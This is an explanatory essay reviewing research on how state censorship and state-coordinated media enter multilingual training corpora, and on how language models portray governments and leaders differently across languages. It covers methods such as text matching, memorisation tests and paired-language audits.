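Wikipedia is often the largest source of edited text in a small language, and developers value it for that, but governments can easily weaken it by blocking access. China, Iran, Turkey and Uzbekistan have all blocked it at some point (Yang and Roberts, 2021, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*). China blocked the whole Chinese-language edition in May 2015, which reduced its traffic by about 3 million page views a day, and later blocked every other edition.

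Blocking an encyclopedia can reduce contributions from outside the blocked country as well as within it. Yang and Roberts cite research on an earlier Chinese block, in 2005, after which contributors outside China also wrote less because fewer people would read their work. An edition's own administrators can also distort it. For about a decade until 2020, a group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia and shut out editors who disagreed.

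In China the block helped a domestic rival, Baidu Baike, which had 16 million entries by 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its staff review every edit before publication, and editors must register under their real names. Entries on national leaders, political figures and the military may cite only government outlets such as Xinhua. The site had no entry for the activist Chen Guangcheng or for the June 4th Incident, the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry for Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders of 1989, the site returned an error.

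Yang and Roberts then tested whether such differences carry over into software. They used word embeddings, a technique older than today's language models, which here represented each word as a list of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the distance between "democracy" and "chaos" indicates how closely a body of text associates them. Another team had already trained embeddings on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. Yang and Roberts measured whether groups of political words were closer to favourable or unfavourable terms in each.

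The comparison of Baidu Baike and Wikipedia used two sets of terms. One reflected Communist Party propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity set against words for chaos and decline. The other was a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words. In the table, a negative number means Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia, and a positive number means it is more favourable. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

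| Subject | Propaganda terms | General terms |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Collective action, such as protest | −0.66 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 (opposite to prediction) |

The last row bears on missing text. Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to treat dissidents harshly, but on the general terms it did not. Their explanation is that the encyclopedia has so little about these people that the embeddings learned hardly any associations for them. To check, they used Google to count the pages that link to each of 18 denounced figures. Chinese Wikipedia had more pages than Baidu Baike for two thirds of them, despite being a sixteenth of its size.

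That check would work in any language with two collections of text to compare. A researcher draws up a list of names, counts the pages in each collection that mention each name, and compares the ratio of the counts with the relative size of the collections. Google's counts are rough, so searching the collections directly would be better. The embedding method misses words that are entirely absent from one collection, because it can compare only words that occur in both. Yang and Roberts had to drop six of their words for that reason.

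In the next test, the researchers labelled about 5,000 Chinese news headlines by hand as positive, negative or neutral. They trained programs to predict these labels, using the same headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. They then tested the programs on 12,628 other headlines that contained the study's political words.

The choice of embeddings hardly changed overall accuracy, but it did change which mistakes the programs made. The best program scored 82.8 per cent with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6 per cent with Wikipedia's. With Baidu Baike's, the programs rated headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively than with Wikipedia's, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. For example, one program using Baidu Baike's embeddings gave a negative rating to a headline in which Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped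 that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. With Wikipedia's embeddings, it rated the headline positive, as the human readers had. There was no consistent difference in the ratings of headlines about surveillance, social control and the Party itself.

A developer who looked only at the accuracy scores would have preferred Baidu Baike. Ordinary quality tests can miss this kind of damage completely, so finding a gap in the record requires a test on the missing subject.

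Yang and Roberts could not separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias, such as who writes for them and what those people know. The embeddings they studied are also much simpler than a modern language model, which is trained on far more text from many languages. The imbalance in the text remains, though. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, Waight and colleagues found about 41 times as many documents matching state-coordinated media as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, and 16 times as many as from Baidu's sites. So Baidu supplies about two and a half times as many documents as Wikipedia.

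### Afghanistan, in Pashto

Pashto, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, shows how the checks work together. FineWeb-2 has 640,000 Pashto pages, of which about 38,000 (5.9 per cent) come from state media. By Li and colleagues' figures, about 26,000 of those come from independent outlets and 12,000 from controlled ones. On that count, Pashto appears well supplied with independent news.

The independent pages most likely come from the BBC and Deutsche Welle, which both publish in Pashto. In October 2023 the BBC announced that it had blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl, so its share should shrink in later crawls. Counting the BBC's Pashto addresses in the index for each crawl would show whether it has. If so, Deutsche Welle would be the main independent source, and its robots.txt file would be the most important one to read.

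RFE/RL still has an Afghan section, and its pages set no limit on indexing. Khaama Press, an Afghan site, has Pashto and Persian editions, and its pages carry a tag that allows search engines to index them, as in Rahmati (2026), *Tajikistan's Asia-Plus Launches Persian-Language Service on 35th Independence Anniversary*. Its menu also lists Uzbek, but that entry leads nowhere, so it helps to open each edition and look for recent dates. These tags are meant for search engines. To learn what an AI crawler may fetch, a researcher has to read each site's robots.txt and then request a page under the crawler's name. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues fetched each site's robots.txt three times from seven places around the world, because some sites respond differently by region. They also loaded the home page to tell a missing file from a dead site.

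More news is available in Dari, the other main language, because it is a form of Persian and Afghans can read news written for Iranians and Tajiks. Rahmati also reports a new service from the independent Tajik group Asia-Plus. The only comparable outside source for Pashto is Pakistan, whose state outlets have only about 2,500 pages in all languages other than English.

A Pashto corpus built today can therefore draw only on a few foreign broadcasters (at least one of them closed to Common Crawl), a small number of Afghan sites, and the state outlets. Afghanistan's state media have about 18,000 pages in Dari, Pashto and other non-English languages, all labelled "controlled". These pages need sorting by date, because those from before the Taliban took over the government in August 2021 present the leaders of the republic it overthrew.

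## Tracing official wording into training data and models

When a commercial newspaper, a district office or a factory copies a paragraph from the party press, the copy appears on a site that no list of state media includes. Finding these copies requires searching for the wording itself. Waight and colleagues did this for Chinese, first in CulturaX and then in commercial models.

### Matching five words at a time

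The search needs a reference collection of text that the government wrote or chose. Most of the team's collection came from earlier work by some of its members, who had gone through about 10 million articles from Chinese party and commercial newspapers and identified 530,694 that the papers had probably printed on a central directive between 2012 and 2022. The other 198,872 articles came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that Alibaba developed, reportedly with the Communist Party's Publicity Department, to teach users Xi Jinping Thought. Removing duplicates left about 622,000 articles.

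The researchers compared these with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX. Chinese is written without spaces, so a program first split each document into words. It then compared the runs of five consecutive words in two documents using cosine similarity, which ranges from 0 (no runs in common) to 1 (the same runs in the same proportions).

Two invented sentences show the arithmetic. A state agency writes:

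*The president stressed the need to further improve the welfare of the people.*

A factory's website has:

*At our annual meeting, managers stressed the need to further improve the welfare of staff.*

The agency's sentence has 13 words and therefore nine five-word runs. The factory's has 15 words and 11 runs. The two sentences share five runs, from "stressed the need to further" to "further improve the welfare of", so the score is 5 / √(9 × 11), or about 0.50. A third sentence, *The president said that living standards must keep rising*, makes much the same point as the agency's but scores 0, because the method detects copying and not paraphrase.

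Waight and colleagues counted a document as a match if it scored at least 0.2 against any article in the reference collection. Two pages of equal length reach that score if they share a fifth of their runs. A page that reprints an entire article among unrelated material matches only if it is at most 25 times as long as the article, because √(1/25) is 0.2.

The researchers chose the cut-off after two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether the overlap came from copying, either from one another or from a shared source. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6 per cent involved copying and the other 94.8 per cent. Some of the weakest matches are therefore probably stock phrases that two writers used independently.

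The assistants also judged whether the two documents had the same main subject. They most often answered that there was no main subject, usually because the web page mixed several items. A typical match is a page containing some official passages, and few matches are complete reprints.

### Official text on pages about politics

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, share substantial wording with state-coordinated media. The rate is about the same for documents that mention soccer or the weather, but it ranges from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent for those that name leaders or political institutions. It is highest for documents about full meetings of the party's Central Committee.

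The overall rate of 1.64 per cent is low because most of the Chinese web has nothing to do with politics. A hair-styling business's site, for example, has the second-largest number of Chinese documents in CulturaX, at 110,622. Official text still makes up a large part of the training data on the subjects the government cares about most, though a developer who saw only the overall rate might decide it was too rare to matter. For other languages too, the share of official text among pages that name the president, the parliament or the cabinet would be more useful than its share of all pages, or even of all news.

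The 24 per cent figure depends on the choice of keywords, though. A document counted as a page about a Central Committee meeting only if it contained the formal terms for the party, the committee and the plenary session. Official writers use those terms constantly, but someone complaining about the leadership in a chat forum may not use any of them. The figure is therefore a share of pages in fairly formal language. A leader's name is a more neutral filter, and a keyword list for another country should also include nicknames and informal terms.

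Only 12.2 per cent of the matching documents come from a known government site or one of 3,383 Chinese news sites. Those sites supply 7.64 per cent of all Chinese documents, so a page on one of them is only about 1.7 times as likely to match as a page elsewhere. The ten sites with the most matches include a Beijing party committee's site, Xinhua and the central government's portal, but also a biotech company, a site for reading fiction and a machine manufacturer, each with more than 1,500 matching documents. Together, the ten account for less than 1 per cent of all matches.

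The list of sites is incomplete, so the true official share is probably somewhat higher. Even so, deleting every known government and news site would leave most of the matching text in the corpus. Waight and colleagues think some of this text got there because newspapers have to carry the scripts and the crawler collects the newspapers. They think it more commonly got there because standard official language spread across the Chinese internet, where people repeat it without being told to.

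The team's most quoted comparison, which it also uses in its article for Good Authority, is a ratio of 41 to 1 between official text and Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio needs adjusting because it compares text matched by wording with a count of web addresses. For a fairer comparison, the team searched CulturaX for the wording of 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way, and only 0.13 per cent of documents matched. By that measure, official text is about 12 times as common, which is still a large gap given that the two reference collections are similar in size.

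State-coordinated media is also more common in some corpora than in others. The team's web page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* compares the five collections that make up CulturaX, and the rate is highest in mC4, at 2.1 per cent.

### What a model can recite

CulturaX is public, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude may have used different data or filtered out state sources. To test this, Waight and colleagues relied on memorisation, the tendency of language models to reproduce some training text almost word for word, especially text that appears many times in the data.

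They used a statistical method (lasso regression) to pick the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web pages, and about as many that were typical of the other pages. They gave a model the first ten words of each phrase and asked it to continue, with its output randomness set to zero. They then measured the edit distance between the model's continuation and the real ending, which is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They counted a phrase as memorised if this distance was below 0.4.

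If the real ending is "the welfare of the people" and the model writes "the welfare of the nation", six of 25 characters differ, so the distance is 0.24 and the phrase counts as memorised. This tolerance allows for small differences in punctuation, but it can also let through a change of meaning. For example, one official phrase describes countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence. A model completed it to describe countries that want to develop while keeping their distinctive culture, and this counted as memorised at a distance of 0.37.

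The researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest of which was GPT-4o. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. The comparison is demanding because many of the web phrases are boilerplate that a vast number of sites copy, such as the notice that reposting an article does not imply agreement with it. Longer phrases of 30 words gave lower rates but much the same pattern, except in GPT-3.5. The researchers estimated that the official phrases were less predictable than the web ones, so easier guessing does not explain the result.

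Slogans are a weak test of whether a model was trained on whole articles, because each one appears in thousands of places. The team therefore took 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, picked three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave five models the first half of each passage. The models produced 50 near-copies of 37 different passages, and Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50.

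Some of these examples are more convincing than others. Three models continued a report on a 2015 interest-rate cut with the correct new rates, 5.1 per cent for loans and 2.25 per cent for deposits, in nearly the official wording. Four models completed the condolence message Xi Jinping sent Vladimir Putin after an airliner caught fire in Moscow. But Xi's message after the Beirut port explosion uses almost the same sentences, so a model could complete either one after reading many similar messages.

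*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website, repeats the phrase test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Completion rates are much higher than in the older models, and the newer models still complete official phrases more often than ordinary web phrases. A rise was to be expected, because larger models generally memorise more.

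Part of the rise may come from changes to the test. The older models could write up to 64 tokens, and the newer ones up to 256. The newer models were also told to continue the text without comment, because some of them had started to analyse it instead. The ending now counts as a match anywhere in the continuation, rather than only at the beginning. The team rescored the older models the same way, but a longer continuation still gives more places for a match, especially when official writing repeats the same formulas. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within one model is therefore safer than comparing old and new models.

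A high rate is good evidence that the phrase was in the model's training data, probably many times, but it doesn't show where the phrase came from. A dissident's essay that quotes a slogan to mock it exposes the model to the same words as the party newspaper does.

Models memorise only a small fraction of their training data, so a low rate of reproducing official wording proves very little about how much of it they were trained on. Waight and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, memorised about 1 per cent of its training data.

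Memorisation also doesn't show a model's tone, which can only be found by testing its answers. A model may complete a slogan perfectly but explain it critically when a user asks what it means, and a model that can't recite any official sentence may still describe a president the way official articles do.

### Same event, different framing

The Chinese studies trace wording, but what readers take from a news report also depends on its framing, meaning which facts it includes, what it calls things and whom it treats as legitimate. Text matching will miss an article that adopts the official framing without copying any official phrases.

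Li and colleagues measured framing in a case study of Crimea, the Ukrainian peninsula that Russia annexed in 2014. They took 246,984 articles from Russia's controlled outlets and 22,017 from Ukraine's. Language models split each article into factual statements, rewrote each statement to make sense without the article, and translated those in Russian or Ukrainian into English. A clustering program grouped the statements by topic. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the two countries' statements on each Crimean topic, with the labels "Source A" and "Source B" in place of the countries' names.

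The table shows four of the topics in Russian- and Ukrainian-language articles.

| Topic | Share of statements from Russian outlets | Russian outlets' emphasis | Ukrainian outlets' emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge over the Kerch Strait, from Russia to Crimea | 96.0% | Construction milestones and economic benefits | Damage to archaeology and shipping |
| 2014 referendum on joining Russia | 64.6% | 96.77% support and historical ties | Breach of international law |
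| Canal that supplied Crimea with water | 35.3% | Crimea's water shortage and plans for desalination | Infrastructure on the mainland |
| Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars | 31.9% | Doubts about its legitimacy and links to extremism | Russian persecution and rulings by the UN and its court |

The second column measures attention and the last two measure presentation. Both affect what a model learns. If nearly all the statements about the bridge come from Russian outlets, a model trained on this text would learn mainly about construction milestones, even if the corpus included every Ukrainian article on the subject.

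In the English-language articles, a single verb can change how an event is portrayed. A Russian outlet states that "The Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia in March", and a Ukrainian one that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula in early 2014". The sentences share no five-word sequence, so text matching would treat them as unrelated even though they describe the same event.

Hiding the countries' names probably did little to blind the model, since it could recognize a source that called the annexation a "reunification". The extraction instructions also excluded opinion, hyperbole and editorial comment, so the comparison covers only the framing inside factual sentences and probably understates how much the articles differ. Translating the Russian and Ukrainian articles into English could also have softened or sharpened some terms before the comparison.

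Li and colleagues also tried a simpler measure on the English articles about Crimea. They wrote 19 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an article describes Crimea as part of Russia or quotes Russian officials as its main sources. For each article, a program selected ten of these one at a time, always choosing the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the article's country. It chose the question about Crimea being part of Russia for 93.9 per cent of the articles, and one about whether the article was mainly about diplomatic negotiations for 85.7 per cent.

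The question about negotiations helps tell the two countries' articles apart because their outlets cover different things, which is not necessarily a sign of bias. Researchers should therefore choose questions for what they reveal about how a leader is portrayed, not only for how well they separate the sources. For Turkmenistan, useful questions might be whether an article credits the president personally with a new law, whether it mentions power cuts, and whether it quotes anyone outside the government. A person can check these answers by reading the article more easily than they can check a similarity score.

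### Repeating the work in a low-resource language

Neither team has run text matching on a low-resource language. Outside China, Waight and colleagues compared models' answers without searching the training text, while Li and colleagues identified state media by web address. The first obstacle to text matching in a low-resource language is building a reference collection, since the work on official Chinese scripts drew on a decade of newspapers and a long study of how to recognise a directive.

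A state news agency's own output is the obvious substitute for scripted articles. Waight and colleagues tested this by comparing 7.2 million Xinhua articles and 89,793 transcripts from the evening news on state television with a 5 per cent sample of Chinese CulturaX. Political pages again had the highest match rates. All the rates were higher than with the scripted articles, even for soccer and the weather, because Xinhua covers those too. A search based on agency output therefore finds ordinary news copy as well as the official line, so it is even more important to limit it to pages that name leaders or institutions.

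Li and colleagues' dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains state media articles in many smaller languages. These articles come from FineWeb-2, so a search of FineWeb-2 would find all of them again. A researcher should count only matches at other URLs, or search a different corpus such as CulturaX. The dataset has few articles for some countries, including Turkmenistan, where it would be better to collect the state news agency's archive from its own site.

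A researcher could also look for scripts directly by searching for text that several newspapers print on the same day. This would be quick with only a handful of newspapers in the country. But newspapers everywhere print identical agency reports without any order from the government, so an identical editorial about the president is much stronger evidence of a script than an identical article about an earthquake.

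The settings for Chinese will need adjusting for other languages. Khmer, like Chinese, doesn't put spaces between words, so the result depends on how well a program can separate them. Turkmen and Kazakh add endings to words, and one changed ending prevents a match on every five-word run that contains the word. Shorter runs, or runs of letters, may work better. For each language, two people who read it should judge sample pairs at each level of similarity and set a new cut-off, as the assistants did for Chinese.

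FineWeb-2 has so few Turkmen pages that one person can search them all on an ordinary computer and read many of the matches. But some keywords will appear on very few pages, so their match rates will be imprecise. If 60 of 300 pages about parliament match, for example, the rate is 20 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points in either direction.

The most useful benchmark would be an outside broadcaster in the same language. For Turkmen, a researcher could apply the same matching method to articles from RFE/RL and the state agency, then compare how often each outlet's wording appears on other sites. This would control for how often sites copy news in general, which the Wikipedia comparison doesn't do very well.

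The memorisation test is likely to be much less informative, because models memorise text they have seen many times, and even official slogans may be too rare in Turkmen or Uyghur for a model to recite. A rate near zero would be uninformative, but a clear difference between official phrases and an outside broadcaster's phrases would be strong evidence of exposure. The test should allow long continuations, because many models split words in smaller languages into more tokens and may not finish the phrase within 64.

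Framing may be the easiest part to study because it doesn't require an archive of scripts, but it does require two sources with different accounts of the same government. In Belarusian, these could be the official outlets and the Polish-funded channel Belsat, which both cover President Lukashenko. In Uyghur, they could be China's outlets and Radio Free Asia. Where no outside outlet publishes in the language, a researcher can translate the official articles and compare them with reporting in English or Russian, then have a native speaker check that the translation keeps the official terms.

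## Auditing how models portray leaders and governments across languages

To learn how a finished model describes a president, a researcher has to question it and compare its answers. The most developed method is the paired-language audit, which Waight and colleagues ran first on China and then on 37 other countries.

### How a paired-language audit works

The researcher chooses a country and fills in a set of question templates. Waight and colleagues used the same templates for every country in their cross-national audit:

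| Subject | Prompts per country | Typical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The country as a whole | 15 | Is it a democracy? What is your view of it? |
| Its institutions | 84 | Are its national elections fair and just? Is its legal system corrupt? |
| Its leaders | 36 | Is this person a good leader? A dictator? |

The institution prompts come from seven questions about 12 institutions, including the courts, the political parties and the central bank. The leader prompts come from nine questions about four politicians. Some questions suggest a virtue and others a fault, so a model that tends to answer yes does not automatically appear to portray its subjects favourably.

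The researcher then asks every question twice, once in English and once in the country's own language. For a question about Turkmenistan's elections, the model writes one answer in English and another in Turkmen. A program translates each answer into the other language so the judge can't tell them apart by language. The judge compares the two English texts, then the two Turkmen texts, and each time picks the one that reflects more positively on Turkmenistan.

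Translating both ways also helps offset any preference a judge has for more natural prose. In the English pair, one text is an original and the other is a translation, which may read less naturally. In the Turkmen pair, the other text is the original, so the preference should roughly cancel when the researcher averages the two verdicts. It will cancel less well if the program translates into Turkmen much worse than out of it.

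The score is the share of prompts on which the local-language answer is more favourable, so 50 per cent would mean no difference between the languages. If the Turkmen answer is more favourable on 100 of 134 prompts, the score is 75 per cent. The standard error is √(0.746 × 0.254 / 134), or about 0.038, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 67 to 82 per cent. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula treats the prompts as independent and some are nearly the same question, such as "Is she a good leader?" and "Is she a great leader?"

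The score measures how often one answer is more favorable than the other, not by how much, so a high score does not mean that the Turkmen answers are flattering. For example, an answer that calls a president authoritarian but credits him with stability will beat one that calls him a dictator.

### China, with human judges and real questions

Waight and colleagues first used human judges because a model judge might have its own biases. In November 2023 they put 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants then used their own knowledge to decide which answer in each pair was more positive. All were fluent in Chinese and had either grown up in China or studied its politics at length.

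They picked the Chinese-language answer 75.3 per cent of the time when the question was about China and 52.8 per cent when it was not. The second figure rules out a general tendency for GPT-3.5 to be more positive in Chinese.

That average combines quite different cases, though. Most of the judges preferred the Chinese-language answer on some of the questions about other countries and the English one on others. A larger audit with model judges, covering six countries with 828 prompts, suggests why. In several of the models, the Chinese-language answers were also kinder to Russia and North Korea. For these two countries, the judges preferred the Chinese-language answer between 53.5 and 77.8 per cent of the time. A press system that promotes its own government also promotes that government's friends, so an audit limited to questions about the home country will miss part of the effect.

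For prompts about China itself, the model judges chose the Chinese-language answer 68.8 per cent of the time with Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent with GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent with GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent with Claude 3 Opus. The share was higher for the larger model from each company. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Opus judged the Claude models, and correcting the results against a sample of human labels changed them little.

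Researchers wrote all these questions, and ordinary users might ask different ones. The team therefore repeated the test with 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every question mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The team also read 1,003 Chinese conversations from WildChat that contained a political keyword, and found 98 that were actually about Chinese politics. In 46 of these, users wanted the model to write something, often for school or work. Only 29 were requests for an answer, such as "How do you evaluate Li Keqiang?", about the former premier. Opinion questions like those in the audit were a minority of these political conversations, and nobody in the project measured the slant of Chinese-language school essays about the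 Party written by models. Those essays may matter more, since students hand them in and others read them.

### Thirty-seven countries

To see whether the Chinese pattern holds elsewhere, Waight and colleagues applied their 70 per cent rule on language exclusivity to national official languages, using figures from the reference work Ethnologue. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) gives independent support for this kind of rule. It found that changing the prompt language moved a model's opinions towards a particular country's more effectively when only one country used the language. Prompts in Spanish tended to produce roughly the average opinion of the Spanish-speaking world.

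The language also had to be one of 160 that a standard program can detect in Common Crawl, and GPT-4o had to handle it reliably. The team tested reliability by having GPT-4o translate 108 English prompts into the language and back, then measuring how close the results were to the originals.

The audit used 6,051 prompts. Of these, 4,941 were about the 37 remaining countries, and the rest were about the United States and China, to check that the effect was specific to the home country. The team ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet in early 2025. They measured media control by each country's average score on the World Press Freedom Index for 2022 and 2023, years that match the period of the models' training data.

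The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the local language was more favorable than the one in English. In countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the local language. Waight and colleagues think competition between news outlets may explain this, since critical news sells.

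Only ten countries are at the bottom of the scale, six in the "very serious" band (India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan and Vietnam) and four in the "difficult" band (Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand and Uzbekistan). Their governments control news in very different ways, and some leave private newspapers a good deal of room. The audit therefore provides much stronger evidence of a trend across countries than of anything about a single country.

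Comparing answers across languages also cannot separate the effect of the press from people's tendency to write warmly about their own country. *Same question, different history* (2026) found that models credit different nations with the same invention depending on the language of the question, even on subjects where no government has much at stake.

### The same audit on newer models

The companies had largely retired all four models by the time *Nature* published the paper, so the team reran the audits on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They also added China to the plot as a thirty-eighth country, using results from the separate Chinese audit, which had somewhat different prompts. The correlation between press freedom and the local-language score was −0.89, where −1 would mean that all the points fell on a straight line. A line drawn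 through the points would account for about 79 per cent of the variation between countries.

Two changes in method make the old and new scores hard to compare directly. First, six model judges from different companies now rate most of the answers, which reduces the influence of any one judge. Only one judge rates the answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Second, the team now drops any prompt that the model refused in either language, according to *Cross-National Audit*, its page on the rerun. The original audit passed refusals to the judge, and a refusal usually loses to an answer with some content. A model that declined to discuss a president in English but answered in Turkmen would therefore appear to favour him in Turkmen.

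Excluding refusals removes a false signal but also loses data. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 per cent of the prompts, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent, so about a third of its audit is missing.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows a basic limit of paired-language audits, which measure the difference between two answers and so can miss a slant that both share. On questions about China, its Chinese-language answer was judged the more favourable to the government only 59 per cent of the time, which makes it look like one of the more even-handed models. *Model Audit*, another of the team's pages, explains that its English answers are already strongly favourable to the Chinese government. In English it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", the Party's own phrase, and the legal system as fundamentally fair.

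*Cross-Model Audit* compares models with each other while keeping the language the same. Nine models in two languages make 18 entries. For each country, the judges compared pairs of these entries, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the wins and losses into one ranking. This statistical method gives each entry a strength, and the odds that one entry beats another are the ratio of their strengths. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which comes from the same developer as one of the two judges, ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages. Its strength was about 40 times that of the average entry, so it would win about 98 per cent of comparisons with an average opponent.

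If a model learned about Turkmenistan mostly from official sources in every language, its answers in Turkmen and English would match, and comparing them would give a score of 50 per cent. To find out whether a portrait reflects official sources, and not just whether it changes with the language, an auditor has to compare models or score each answer on its own.

### The smaller effect for named leaders

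The headline results pool all three kinds of question. When Waight and colleagues separated them, the questions about countries and institutions showed the main pattern, but the questions about leaders showed much smaller differences between free and unfree countries. The Claude models stayed near 50 per cent. This result bears most directly on how models portray presidents, but it is in the paper's supplement, and neither the abstract nor the article for Good Authority mentions it.

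The pooled score can easily hide a different result on leader questions. These make up 1,278 of the 4,941 prompts about the 37 countries, or 26 per cent, while questions about institutions account for 63 per cent. A country where the local-language answer won 80 per cent of the other questions but only half of the leader questions would still have an overall score of about 72 per cent.

Waight and colleagues think the likely cause is Claude's general reluctance to discuss politics, especially specific politicians. This would produce scores near 50 per cent, because a judge choosing between two polite refusals chooses almost at random. If they are right, the finding reflects post-training. The model might still have learned the official portrayal, and a differently worded question might elicit it.

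The explanation fits the team's own Chinese audit less well. Of its 144 prompts about China, 45 were about Mao Zedong, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. Claude 3 Opus scored 88.2 per cent overall, or 127 of the 144. Even if the Chinese-language answer won all 99 questions about the country and its institutions, it must also have won at least 28 of the 45 about leaders, or 62 per cent. So Opus portrayed named leaders differently in the two languages. However, three of the five were dead, and a model may judge Mao more readily than a sitting president.

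The design of the cross-national audit suggests another explanation. The team asked GPT-4o to list each country's most prominent politicians, and used two from the government and two from the opposition. GPT-4o listed no opposition figures for Vietnam or Turkmenistan and no incumbents for Haiti. In the other countries, half of the leader questions were therefore about opposition politicians, whom state media would be expected to ignore or attack. The judge chose the answer more favourable to the country, whichever politician the question named.

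Suppose that the local-language answers are kinder to the two incumbents in 70 per cent of cases and harsher on the two opposition figures in 70 per cent. If the judge treats a harsh answer about an opposition politician as unfavourable to the country, the leader score is 50 per cent, because the two differences cancel out even though both run in the direction official media would push them. If the judge treats harshness towards the opposition as support for the government, the score is 70 per cent. The pooled figure doesn't show which reading the judge used, or whether it used the same one each time.

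The Good Authority article describes the score as the share of answers more favourable to the regime, the governing party or government leaders. That description fits the questions about incumbents but not those about their opponents.

The rerun on newer models does not settle the matter, because *Cross-National Audit* pools the leader, institution and country prompts into one score per country, with no separate figure for leaders. Dropping refusals should make the leader questions more informative, since it removes the coin tosses, but models probably refuse these questions most often. In the Chinese audit, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the prompts, and refusals of questions about non-Chinese leaders often cited a policy of not interfering in other countries' affairs.

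The data and code are public, so someone could separate the leader questions, divide them into incumbents and opposition, and look at Vietnam and Turkmenistan, where only incumbents appear. The samples would be small, though. One country's score has a margin of error of about 16 points either way with all 36 leader prompts, and 23 points with only the 18 about incumbents. The existing data could show whether leaders as a group differ from institutions, but could hardly show whether a model flatters a particular president.

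### The governments that nobody audited

Khmer, Amharic, Burmese, Belarusian and Uyghur are not among the 37 languages. Waight and colleagues list the languages that passed their filters but don't say why each of the others failed. The rules suggest some reasons. Uyghur is official only in a region of China. Belarusian is a national language, but Russian is far more widely used in Belarus. Khmer, Amharic and Burmese are each national languages with most of their speakers in one country, so the translation test is the most likely obstacle.

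Passing that test doesn't depend only on how much text a language has. Khmer failed even though it has nearly seven times as many pages in FineWeb-2 as Turkmen, which passed. Turkmen is closely related to Turkish and uses the Latin alphabet, so GPT-4o's training on Turkish may have helped it with Turkmen, an advantage Khmer lacks.

The gap extends beyond these five languages. South Africa is the only African country in the audit, and it is represented by Afrikaans, which most South Africans do not speak as a first language. No Arab country qualifies, because more than 20 countries share Arabic. Persian does not qualify either, because Iran and Afghanistan both use it, but Tajik, a form of Persian written in Cyrillic script, does.

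These exclusions make sense for testing a theory, because a language with several governments behind it gives an unclear result, and a model that can't write Khmer can't produce a fair comparison in it. But they leave the least published evidence on some of the exclusive, scarce languages where the theory predicts the strongest effect. The translation test also reflects what GPT-4o could do in early 2025, and newer models might well pass it in Khmer or Amharic.

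*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that regulators, public benchmarks and academic auditors use English almost exclusively. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) reports that auditors have also concentrated on commercial models with heavy safety training and largely overlooked models retrained for one region. Speakers of small languages may be more likely than most people to use these regional models.

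Some recent audits include smaller languages, but none tests how models portray the leaders of the countries where those languages are spoken. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) measured the political stance of models with 62 statements in each of more than 20 languages. The average was 1.18 for Amharic, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 to 2.22, and −1.10 for English, on the other side of neutral. The average for Pashto was 0.58, with an interval that includes zero. Models therefore seem to take different political positions in Amharic and English, but their stance on general political statements does not show how they portray Ethiopia's prime minister.

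The fullest audit of an unfree country outside the 37 is about Iran. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, produced with the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh, collected 1,152 answers from seven models in August 2026. The questions covered six subjects, including the 2022 protests, the nuclear programme and the hijab, and most were in Persian. A model judge scored each answer separately, giving 1 if it followed the Iranian state's account, 2 if it was balanced, 3 if it challenged that account and 0 if the model refused. This avoids the DeepSeek problem, because an answer that follows the official account gets a 1 whatever the same model writes in English.

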